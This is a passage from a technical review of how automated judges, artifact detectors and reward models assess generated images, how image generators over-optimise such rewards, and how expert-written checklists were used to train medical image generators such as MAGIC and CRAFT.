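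Newer models may be better at recognizing violations of physics and common sense, but the two benchmarks compared here differ too much to measure any improvement. On one, GPT-4o scored below chance on physics. On the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all four of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly for 64% of images with defects such as impossible reflections or garbled text, but for only 42% of images with a single warped or smeared part. Claude Opus 4.6 instead scored higher on the warped or smeared parts.

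### Adapting a judge with a few hundred labels

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, argue that vision-language models already have the knowledge to detect malformed bodies and need only better prompting. Their system asks a separate question about each type of defect, such as a missing arm or a distorted hand, and calls the image defective if any answer is yes. Software crops the image around each person, and the model sees the close-up with the whole image and ten labelled examples. A language model rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that work best on labelled images.

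Across five datasets, this approach raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.22 to 0.80 for GPT-4o. With 400 training images instead of up to 5,000, the system still scored 0.74, while the best detector that other researchers had trained on tens of thousands of images scored 0.76.

These scores look better than they are because most of the test images are defective. The paper lists defect rates between 65% and 71% for the five datasets, so a program that always answered "defective" would have an average F1 of about 0.81. The adapted Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% of the defective images, and 75.5% of the images it flagged were defective. Given the listed defect rates, those figures imply that it also flagged about 60% of the clean images, up from about 20% before the adaptation.

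A few hundred labels were enough to make the models report defects much more often and match specialised detectors on this measure. The system separates good images from bad ones better than chance, but as a filter it would discard too many good images. A score that gives errors on clean and defective images equal weight would better reflect its value for steering.

The labels are also uncertain. Burgess and colleagues had ten people look for malformed hands in 600 of the images. By majority vote, they identified only 62% of the images labelled as defective. The disagreements often involved small or blurred hands, crowded scenes and stylised pictures.

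### Detectors trained on marked regions

Several datasets record where in an image people saw a fault. In RichHF-18K, a 2024 dataset, people marked points on the image. Xiao and colleagues report that it contains about 82,000 marked faults in 11,000 images. In PAL4VST, people outlined about 41,000 faulty regions. A network trained on outlines predicts whether each pixel belongs to a fault, and training penalises each wrong pixel.

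Xiao and colleagues trained such a network on their own outlines. The table compares it with the vision-language models.

| Category of fault | Faults marked in the dataset | Faulty pixels found by the trained network | F1, GPT-4o | F1, best of the other four models | F1, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted edges and shapes | 10,277 | 50.1% | 59.5 | 71.1 | 56.7 |
| Malformed symbols | 1,980 | 54.2% | 91.7 | 49.0 | 30.6 |
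| Unnatural textures | 1,751 | 9.1% | 9.3 | 32.9 | 29.9 |
| Wrong colours | 297 | 2.5% | 0.0 | 14.6 | 9.4 |
| Wrong structure or arrangement | 3,139 | 23.5% | 40.5 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
| Violated common sense | 459 | 2.2% | 32.3 | 18.7 | 19.2 |
| Violated physics | 299 | 0.3% | 9.1 | 17.1 | 12.0 |

The network found about half of the distorted edges and symbols but almost none of the violations of physics, perhaps partly because it was trained on very few examples of them. But the number of examples can't explain everything, because textures and symbols had similar numbers of examples and very different results. The network also tended to mark certain objects, such as horses, whether or not anything was wrong with them.

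Region detectors have trouble with clean images too. LEGION, a detector trained only on generated images, marked a fault in every image that Xiao and colleagues gave it, including real photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested LEGION and two similar detectors on choosing the right box in a defective image. LEGION did best but was right less than half the time, and the other two were close to chance.

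Such detectors also do not always transfer to new images. In Burgess and colleagues' comparison, the detector HADM had an F1 score of 0.87 on its original dataset and 0.61 on another. The datasets differed in both their image generators and their labelling rules, so either could explain the drop. Poor transfer matters for steering because fine-tuning also changes the images the detector must judge.

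### Signals from the generator's own sampling path

A diffusion model's sampling run can itself indicate that an image is going wrong. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) traces some impossible images to samples that end up between two kinds of real image. To see how this happens, suppose that images are single numbers, half of them −1 and half +1. The best prediction of the clean image from a noisy value x_t is then

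x̂₀ = tanh(√ā_t · x_t / (1 − ā_t))

Near the end of sampling, at ā_t = 0.99, the correct prediction is 0 for a noisy value of 0 but 0.76 for a value of 0.01. It almost jumps from −1 to +1 as the noisy value crosses zero. Neural networks tend to learn a smoother curve, so a sample that comes close to zero may stay there and finish at a value such as 0.2, which matches no real image.

In one-dimensional experiments, the predicted clean value (x̂₀) of a valid sample hardly changed towards the end of the run, while that of an impossible sample kept fluctuating. The paper therefore uses the variance of x̂₀ over a range of late steps as a warning signal. This requires no labels or second network, because the sampler already computes x̂₀.

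The signal probably works only when the generator is undecided. A generator that has learned a wrong rule, such as drawing the nucleus of a certain cell slightly outside the membrane, can apply it without any fluctuation. The signal could also flag plausible images. Blood cells mature gradually, so some real cells lie between two named types, and a generator that has seen few of these cells might fluctuate when drawing them even though the result is plausible.

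Later researchers have adapted the idea to other kinds of data. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that the original measure applies only to unconditional generation, and develops versions for models that fill in missing parts of a time series. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) draws on the same variance to control video generators. Neither application involves specialist images, and Sun and colleagues' generator is conditional, since it takes a cell type as input, so the measure might need changes to work with it.

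### Missing detail or missing knowledge

An automated signal can miss a defect because it lacks detail or because it lacks knowledge, and the two problems need different remedies. In Xiao and colleagues' examples, the network trained on outlines recognised distorted letters in images but had difficulty with misspelt words. To detect a misspelling, the network would need to have learned the correct spelling. A sharper image would not help, because every letter is already legible.

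Burgess and colleagues' experiments help to separate the two causes, because they tested close-ups and labelled examples separately. These are the F1 scores on one of their datasets:

| Prompting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole image | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Separate questions with close-ups | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| One question, with labelled examples and improved instructions | 0.83 | 0.74 |
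| All of these | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Close-ups helped both models, so some defects were probably too small to detect in the whole image. Examples and instructions helped far more, especially for GPT-4o. This doesn't prove that the models lacked knowledge, because half of the examples showed defects and may simply have made the models more likely to report them.

Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can detect a defect without reporting it. Qwen3.5 35B flagged a defect in only 21% of the defective images, but picked the correct description for 52% of them when given a list of options. In such cases, the remedy is a lower threshold for reporting defects rather than a larger image or more training.

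For bone marrow cells, a larger image might show whether the chromatin is clumped, which is hard to see at 64 by 64 pixels. But a judge would still need to know that a lymphocyte should have clumped chromatin, and someone has to supply that knowledge through labels, examples or written criteria such as a clinical checklist.

### Which signals detect which defects

Missing variety and copying are defects that can't be seen in a single image. A copy of a real training image looks plausible, and a generator that reproduced its whole training set would have ideal FID, precision and coverage when compared with that set. Measuring each image's distance to the nearest training image would reveal the copying. Precision relies on the same kind of distance, but a distance of zero counts as a success.

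Metrics computed over a whole set of images can also miss images of the wrong class. If a generator swaps the labels "lymphocyte" and "monocyte" and makes equal numbers of both, the combined set of images stays the same. FID and precision can reveal the error only if they are computed for each class separately.

In the table, "partly" means that a signal detects only some cases or detects them unreliably. Where the last column names no study, the entries follow from how the signals work.

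| Defect | Class classifier | FID | Precision and coverage | Vision-language judge | Region-trained detector | Sampling variance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Yes | Only per class | Only per class | If it knows the classes | No | No | Definitions of the signals |
| Broken geometry | Only if it separates classes | Only if common | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, if the generator is undecided | Zhang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues for judges and region detectors; one-dimensional tests for sampling variance |
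| Extra parts | Only if they separate classes | Only if common | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, if the generator is undecided | Zhang and colleagues and Burgess and colleagues for judges and region detectors |
| Violated domain rule | Only if it separates classes | Only if common | Only if the features record it | Partly, for everyday rules | Hardly ever | Not if the generator learned the wrong rule | Zhang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues, on everyday physics and common sense but not medicine |
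| Missing variety | No | Partly, mixed with quality | Coverage, partly | Not from single images | No | No | Räisä and colleagues for coverage |
| Copied training image | No | No, copying improves it | No, copying improves both | Not without the training set | No | No | Definitions of the signals |

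## What happens when a generator is trained hard against an automated reward?

Most tests of automated signals use images from generators that never trained on those signals. Training a generator on a signal changes its images, and the signal may be much less accurate on the new ones. *Reward hacking* occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

### How training finds a reward's mistakes

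Suppose that 60% of a generator's images are good, 39.9% have ordinary flaws, and 0.1% are bad in some unusual way that the reward model overrates. Good images score 2, flawed ones 1 and overrated ones 5. The reward model would score a random good image higher than a random bad one 99.75% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal almost nothing wrong.

Now train the generator towards p(x) · exp(w · reward), where w is the strength of the optimisation (1/α in Uehara and colleagues' notation).

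| Strength w | Average reward | Good images | Flawed images | Overrated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.89 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| 2 | 3.09 | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| 3 | 4.78 | 7% | 0.2% | 93% |

The average reward rises throughout training, while the share of good images rises and then collapses. Flawed images that score the same as good ones only limit how much steering can help, but those that score higher eventually make up most of the generator's output.

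Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Strong optimisation, like guidance in Nguyen and colleagues' molecule experiment, moves the output towards examples that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. The overrated images can look normal. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image greatly inflate a classifier's output.

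### Janus-Pro under four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on different rewards and compared the damage each one caused. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image as a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, but the same rewards apply because reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished image.

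One run used version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPS). Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present. A third used a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assess whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, though the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

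Each run mainly improved the measures most like its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the scores for objects and prompt match. Training on the detector or the alignment scorer did the reverse. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. Three broader measures, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently in any run.

Training against HPS produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, while training against the detector or the alignment scorer produced plain scenes built around a single object. All four rewards led to structural artifacts, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

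### The pair test and ArtifactReward

To test whether existing rewards penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but people had judged one clean and the other defective. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Reward | Preferred the clean image | Tied | Preferred the defective image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
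| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Alignment scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Scorers with similar accuracies can have different problems. The detector and the alignment scorer tied on about 70% of the pairs, so they mostly fail to penalize artifacts, but when they preferred one image, they were right about three-quarters of the time. HPS and DeQA were indistinguishable from chance, given the margin of error of about 7 points for 202 pairs. MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score preferred the defective image more often than chance would explain, so training on them could encourage artifacts.

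ArtifactReward is the team's own addition. It asks a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and takes the probability of "no" as the reward:

R = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes))

As in Burgess and colleagues' system, software repeatedly reworded the question and kept the versions that worked best, in this case on about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from these examples, so 0.80 may overstate accuracy on new images.

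They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added, and GPT-4o scored the results for realism and aesthetics. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the existing reward alone, and the figure after it is for both rewards together. The two versions of Janus-Pro have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
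| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Alignment scorer | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every run, by 0.06 to 0.19. It lowered the aesthetic score by 0.06 to 0.09 in the runs that used HPS, probably because it discouraged the oversaturated colours that HPS rewards. In the other runs, the aesthetic score stayed about the same or rose.

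The table also gives some evidence against the claim that reward hacking caused the artifacts. On the smaller model, realism rose under all four existing rewards. It fell below the original model's score only on the larger model, under HPS and the detector. Scores on another automated benchmark, which measures how faithfully images match reality, barely changed under the existing rewards (0.76 to 0.78 on the smaller model, from 0.76 originally) but reached 0.88 to 0.93 with ArtifactReward. The existing rewards seem mostly to have left structural faults in place rather than created them.

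No humans scored these final images. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was no better than chance at spotting structural faults, and as a vision-language model it may miss some of the same faults that ArtifactReward misses. The improvement is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Staying close to the original generator

The standard safeguard is a Kullback–Leibler penalty on how far the trained generator moves from the original. In the worked example, a stronger penalty means a smaller w, and overrated images are still rare at w = 1, but the penalty works less well in practice than this example suggests.

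In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained video generators with two standard methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO. FlowGRPO includes a penalty for diverging from the original generator, and they ran DanceGRPO without it. After 256 rounds, both trained generators had higher rewards than the original, but people preferred the original's videos. Raising the penalty to ten times its usual weight kept the measured divergence stable, but noisy textures still appeared.

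One proposed explanation is that training compares the new and original networks on noisy images from the new generator. As those images become unusual, the original network's noise estimates become a less reliable reference, because it was trained on few images like them. Small differences at each step can also add up over a sampling run.

Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that it mainly slows training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar hacking, as judged by eye. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by comparing versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 at the same reward, a score of 0.95 for getting the requested objects and their arrangement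 right.

| Penalty weight | Variety among images for one prompt | Distance from the original generator's images |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.302 | – |
| 1 | 0.163 | 133 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 117 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 113 |
| 4 | Did not reach the target reward | Did not reach the target reward |

The penalty preserved some variety, but most of the loss remained, and a heavier penalty kept the generator from reaching the target. On a text-rendering task, the penalty reduced the drift much more, from 219 to 137. Liang and colleagues therefore probably understate the penalty's value, though neither study measured whether the images were plausible.

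Passaro and colleagues raised variety to between 0.199 and 0.218 at the same target by adding a reward that depends on the other images in a group. One version favours images that differ from the rest of the group. Another also favours images that resemble the original generator's output. In *GARDO* (2025), applying the usual penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the most uncertain reward was enough to prevent hacking without slowing the rest of training.

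Ye and colleagues replaced the penalty with ordinary denoising training on real images or on images made in advance by the original generator. These images don't change as the generator is trained, so they remain a reliable reference. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind side-by-side comparisons, mostly of videos, and preferred this method overall in every video setting.

They also tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a reward for legible text. It raised the reward from 0.57 to 0.82, slightly less than the 0.85 the two standard methods reached, but voters preferred its images to theirs by 22 and 53 percentage points. The standard methods had simplified the scenes and filled them with large, central captions. The published votes on images do not include a comparison with the original generator, but this is still good evidence for combining a reward with ordinary training, as Sun and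 colleagues did.

### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping works in the example if training ends near w = 1. But the reward is still rising at that point, so it cannot show that the best stopping point has passed.

Stopping training early also gives up real improvement. Ye and colleagues spent over 15% of their computation on finding good settings for the standard methods, and halved the number of training rounds to limit the damage. FlowGRPO then ended with the same reward as the original model on the smaller model's text-to-video task (0.408), so training brought no measurable gain there. They suggest treating a sudden jump in reward, a sharp drop in its spread, or a rise of more than 10% in the ordinary denoising error as warning signs, though none of these is a proven test.

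A vision-language model can also monitor training for reward hacking. In Ba, Zhang and colleagues' *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o periodically checks images for early signs that each reward is failing, using written descriptions of those signs. If it finds them, the system drops that reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human assessments on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and each check cost about 1.5 cents. Relying on this method would be risky for specialist images, because the model might not recognise their faults.

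### Several rewards together

Combining rewards can help because they may not all overrate the same images. Liang and colleagues found that adding HPS to a reward for correct objects restored the backgrounds that training on the object reward alone had removed. The combination delayed reward hacking, but in long runs the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts.

Ba and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of rewards has a deeper flaw, because the highest score a good image can reach differs between prompts. Suppose the best genuine image scores 0.7 for one prompt and 0.9 for another. If training pushes both towards 0.9, the generator can reach that score on the first prompt only by exploiting the reward.

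The loss they criticise is a constant minus the weighted rewards, and they say the problem is that every prompt shares the same constant. But differentiating the loss removes the constant, so its value cannot affect training. The more likely problem is that higher scores always lower this loss. A separate target for each prompt would provide a stopping point.

The method sets such targets by generating 50 images per prompt before training and scoring each with several rewards. It keeps the images on the *Pareto frontier*. An image is on the frontier if no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Among images scoring (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4), the first two are on the frontier and the third is not. Training then moves the scores of inferior images towards the frontier using optimal transport, which pairs current scores with target scores so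 that the total distance between them is as small as possible.

The project began with four rewards, whose accuracy at predicting human preferences was 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPS, and 88% for both ICT and HP. The GPT-4o monitor eventually removed CLIP and HPS. Training then continued with ICT and HP, using new frontiers drawn from the generator's current images.

| Training method | Images improved on both stronger rewards | Images improved on all four | Human preference for the Pareto method over this one |
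|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 61% |
| HPS alone | 20.8% | 8.0% | 74% |
| Weighted sum of four (2:3:2:3) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 80% |
| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% | – |

People also preferred the Pareto method to the original generator in 76% of comparisons. They preferred it to the weighted sum by at least as large a margin, which suggests that combining all four rewards in a weighted sum brought little or no visible improvement over the original generator. Training on HP alone came closest to the Pareto method, so one accurate reward may be better than a mixture that includes weak ones.

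These preferences are less precise than they look. Ten annotators judged images for 300 prompts, but all the published win rates match whole numbers out of 93. If each rate rests on 93 judgements, the 61% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The annotators judged only prompt match and visual appeal, not plausibility. ArtifactReward is more relevant to plausibility because it measures a fault that the other rewards ignore. Adding more rewards that ignore the same fault would not help.

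### Human feedback in a fixed reward model

A generator can exploit a reward model even when that model was trained on human judgements. HPS was trained on people's choices, yet training Janus-Pro against it produced oversaturated colours and, in the larger version, lower realism. A fixed network trained to imitate a pathologist's verdicts would be just as vulnerable, because the generator would learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

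Sun and colleagues used a fixed reward model of this kind, but their reward-weighted loss optimized against it less strongly than directly maximizing its score would have. The expert's verdicts on the final images also suggest that any exploitation of the reward model did not cancel out the improvement.

Preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but a fixed set of preference pairs also goes out of date. *SAIL* (2026) points out that the images in the set become less and less like the generator's current output.

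### What repeated labelling changes

Fresh labels on the current generator's images help because training makes the reward's mistakes easier to find. In the worked example, finding ten overrated images takes about 10,000 labels at the start, 380 at w = 1 and 26 at w = 2. If the reward model learned from those labels to score such images 0 instead of 5, the share of good images at w = 2 would rise from 57% to 92%. Yoon and colleagues' repeated labelling of fish images worked for the same reason.

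The best evidence on repeated rounds comes from language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, retraining the reward model and optimising against it. A much larger reward model provided the labels instead of humans. Over-optimisation fell from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, presumably because the older labels kept earlier mistakes from returning.

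A team can also update the reward during training without starting over. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes pausing every few hundred steps, grading the latest output (again using a model as the grader), updating the reward model and continuing from the same point.

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used feedback from real people to train an image generator. In each round, a person sorted 128 new images into good and bad and picked the best one. A small network learned to place the good images near the best one, and similarity to the best image became the reward. The next round started from noise close to the noise that had produced good images. On the prompt "1 hand", the share of normal hands rose from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 labels. D3PO had reached 33.3% with about 5,000 labels, although different people judged the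 two methods.

Even after 1,152 labels for a single prompt, about two-thirds of the hands were still abnormal. Expert labels would be more expensive. Four rounds as large as Sun and colleagues' would require 15,744 verdicts from a pathologist. Four rounds of about 394, the smallest set with a noticeable effect in their study, would require 1,576. Training would also have to wait for each batch of verdicts. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* calls collecting human feedback during training impractical, which is fair for general-purpose generators but too sweeping for one that draws 16 cell types. Labelling only the images with unusually high or uncertain rewards might further reduce the number of verdicts needed.

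Repeated labelling can correct only the mistakes that the labeller notices. An annotator who cannot recognise impossible chromatin would approve it in every round, and the updated reward model would learn to reward it.

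## Can a machine apply an expert's criteria in the expert's place?

An expert could write the criteria down once and let a vision-language model apply them to every image, instead of labelling new images in every round of training. *Doctor Approved* tested this with MAGIC, a system that trains a generator to draw 20 skin conditions.

### MAGIC's checklists

A dermatologist designed a checklist for each condition. The team chose conditions that sources such as the Mayo Clinic already describe well. Each checklist has five items: the lesion's location on the body, its type, its shape and size, its colour, and its texture. For erythema multiforme, for example, the image should show bull's-eye lesions 1 to 3 cm across, with a dark centre, a pale ring and a red outer ring.

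The generator is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which the team first fine-tuned on photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a public dataset covering a wide range of skin tones. To make an image, the generator starts from a real photograph of a different disease, adds some noise, and denoises the result towards the requested condition. This changes the lesion but keeps most of the body part. During training, the generator makes two versions of each photograph, and GPT-4o marks every checklist item as met or not met in each version.

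Adding up the marks gives each image a score from 0 to 5, and a simple rule turns the two scores into a preference:

- If neither image scores above 2, both lose.
- If the scores are equal and above 2, both win.
- Otherwise, the image with the higher score wins.

A pair scored 3 and 2 therefore has one winner, while a pair scored 2 and 0 has two losers. Of the 1,024 pairs, 397 had one winner, 295 had two winners and 332 had two losers. The DPO loss needs a winner and a loser, so only 39% of the pairs contained a preference. The paper doesn't explain what the other pairs contributed to training.

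Having a machine apply the criteria saves experts a lot of time. GPT-4o made about 10,000 decisions on 2,048 images, using 100 items that a dermatologist had to write only once. Experts were also supposed to oversee GPT-4o's marks, but the paper doesn't report how often they corrected them.

Some of the items could not have helped much. Both images in a pair come from the same photograph, so location rarely distinguishes them. The texture item for melanoma accepts a smooth, raised, crusted or ulcerated surface, which rules out very little. Other items include properties that no photograph can show, such as "firm on palpation" for squamous cell carcinoma, but GPT-4o had to mark those items anyway.

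### What the experts found

Medical experts scored about 200 images from each generator, ten per condition, against the same checklists. The team also trained ResNet18, a small network, to classify diseases using real photographs combined with each generator's images, and tested it on 3,100 other real photographs.

| Generator | Images meeting at least three of five items | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
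| None (real photographs only) | – | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuned, starting from pure noise | 2.0% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuned, starting from a photograph | 18.5% | 31.5% |
| The same, after reward-based fine-tuning on GPT-4o's marks | 38.9% | 33.5% |
| The same, after preference optimisation on GPT-4o's marks | 55.5% | 38.3% |

GPT-4o's feedback clearly made the images fit the checklists better, and the experts' scores show that the generator was not merely exploiting GPT-4o's mistakes. However, the standard was lenient, and even with preference optimisation, 44.5% of the images failed at least three of the five items. The paper doesn't report whether the experts knew which generator had made each image.

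The last two rows also show the effect of the steering mechanism alone, because both methods drew on the same pool of GPT-4o's marks. Preference optimisation led by 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 26. If a study also changed the source of the marks, readers could mistake a gap of this size for a difference between expert and machine.

### Detailed and one-sentence checklists

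The team repeated the preference optimisation with a single sentence describing each condition instead of a five-item checklist. The classifier's accuracy then rose only to 32.8%, compared with 38.3% with the checklists. GPT-4o was the judge both times, so its medical knowledge cannot explain the difference.

This suggests that the detail in the dermatologist's criteria mattered. But a one-sentence description may also have produced coarser scores, and therefore more ties and fewer usable preferences. The paper does not report how many ties that version produced.

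A second classifier, DINOv2, showed the same pattern, with 51.2% for the short descriptions and 55.0% for the full checklists. This result is less reliable because all four of the paper's figures for the short descriptions are identical to its figures for reward-based fine-tuning, and one set is probably a copying error.

Nobody tested GPT-4o with a checklist that it had written itself. Since public medical websites already describe these 20 conditions, GPT-4o might have produced similar checklists. The experiment shows that detailed criteria help, but it doesn't show that a dermatologist had to write them.

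### How well the judge applies the criteria

*Doctor Approved* doesn't report how often GPT-4o and a dermatologist agreed on individual items. That figure matters because small error rates on individual items add up when two images are compared. Suppose one image actually meets four items and the other meets three, and GPT-4o marks each item correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. MAGIC's rule then picks the better image 58% of the time, picks the worse one 13% of the time, and yields no preference the rest of the time.

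Independent errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs and only slow the training down, but systematic errors push the generator in the same wrong direction every round. If GPT-4o accepted any ring as a bull's-eye lesion, for example, each round would reinforce rings that don't match the real lesion.

Other studies give a rough idea of what agreement to expect. For *SkinCon* (2023), dermatologists labelled photographs from the same public dataset for 48 written concepts, and independent dermatologists agreed with those labels 92% of the time. That figure overstates their agreement, because most of the concepts are rare and it is easy to agree that a rare feature is absent.

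*MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that the medical model Lingshu-32B and three clinicians gave to 1,000 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.60 overall, 0.52 for anatomy and 0.48 for clinical findings, measured by a weighted kappa on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On clinical findings, the model's scores differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.2 points. The cases included written answers as well as images, and none of the clinicians was a dermatologist, so these results don't transfer directly to GPT-4o judging images of skin. They do suggest that a checklist alone doesn't make a model interchangeable with a clinician.

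The MAGIC study also had no generator trained on dermatologists' own labels. Its results are good evidence that written criteria carry part of an expert's knowledge, because experts confirmed the improvement. But without such a generator for comparison, the share of that knowledge that is lost is unknown, and it could be trivial or more than half. Sun and colleagues' bone marrow study can't serve as the comparison because it used different images, a different generator and a different steering mechanism.

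### CRAFT's four rewards

*CRAFT* goes further and has software supply the whole training signal. The system fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four kinds of medical image: skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue, and retinal photographs. Language models generate the text for training, including a description of each real training image and a checklist for each disease.

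Many items on CRAFT's skin checklists, though, match MAGIC's almost word for word, so CRAFT's probably include a dermatologist's criteria.

The rewards rely on MedSigLIP, a network that turns medical images and text into lists of numbers so that their similarity can be calculated.

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Visual description consistency | Similarity to the written description of a real image |
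| Clinical criteria satisfaction | Similarity to the checklist for the disease |
| Diagnostic discriminability | How confidently a classifier recognises the requested disease |
| Semantic feature similarity | Similarity to the real image itself |

Training backpropagates the average of the four rewards into the generator, alongside the ordinary denoising loss. Unlike MAGIC, CRAFT compares each image with the whole checklist at once, producing a single similarity score that cannot show which item an image fails.

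For evaluation, the team calculated similar measures with a different network, SigLIP, and called their average the *Clinical Alignment Score*, or CAS. It also counted the images that scored below the lowest quarter of real images, because a good average can hide many bad images. As a further check, the team used Lingshu to mark the images against the checklists.

Each arrow in the table goes from another generator's result to CRAFT's. The other generator is the best alternative in the first two results columns and an ordinary fine-tuned generator in the last.

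| Images | CAS | Low-scoring images | Checklist pass rate, by Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.376 → 0.417 | 54.2% → 48.7% | 58.0% → 58.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.354 → 0.401 | 68.9% → 60.8% | 47.6% → 56.6% |
| Breast tissue | 0.402 → 0.417 | 86.8% → 52.1% | 69.2% → 81.1% |
| Retina | 0.497 → 0.515 | 89.8% → 77.0% | 91.2% → 99.6% |

Using separate networks for training and evaluation makes it less likely that the generator just learned to exploit MedSigLIP. CRAFT also scored highest on skin photographs and chest X-rays with a third network, MetaCLIP2. But all three networks measured the same four things, mostly against the same kind of machine-written text. Lingshu's scores are more independent, and they hardly changed for skin photographs.

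The checklist reward seems to have contributed little. Removing it lowered the CAS on skin images from 0.417 to 0.411, while removing the classifier reward lowered the score to 0.401. Richer text prompts, without any reward, accounted for about a third of CRAFT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

### What the low-scoring images have in common

The team treats the drop in low-scoring images as a sign that fewer images are clinically implausible. But for skin photographs and chest X-rays, the share of low-scoring images is almost the same as the share that the evaluation classifier assigned to the wrong disease.

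| Generator | Skin, low-scoring | Skin, wrong disease | Chest, low-scoring | Chest, wrong disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | 64.4% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.2% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| CRAFT | 48.7% | 48.0% | 60.8% | 62.5% |

This is probably because the classifier's part of the score is either 0 or 1 for a single image, so a wrong classification lowers the four-part average by 0.25, far more than the other three parts usually vary. On these images, the measure mostly reproduces the output of an ordinary disease classifier, including its systematic errors.

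Breast tissue showed the largest drop, but for a different reason. The classifier recognised the right disease in almost the same share of images from ordinary fine-tuning (47.7%) and from CRAFT (48.6%), so most of the improvement must have come from small shifts in similarity that moved images across the threshold.

A higher CAS also doesn't mean that an image resembles a real one more closely. CRAFT's retinal images scored higher than real photographs on three of the four parts of CAS. The photographs had a higher overall score only because the fourth part compares each of them with itself, which gives a perfect 1.

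### Two physicians and 100 chest X-rays

The best evidence for CRAFT is a human evaluation in which two physicians independently ranked synthetic chest X-rays for 100 randomly chosen cases. They knew the intended diagnosis, but the images appeared in random order without the names of the methods. The physicians judged clinical plausibility, fit to the diagnosis, anatomical realism and overall quality. CRAFT came first in 67% of cases.

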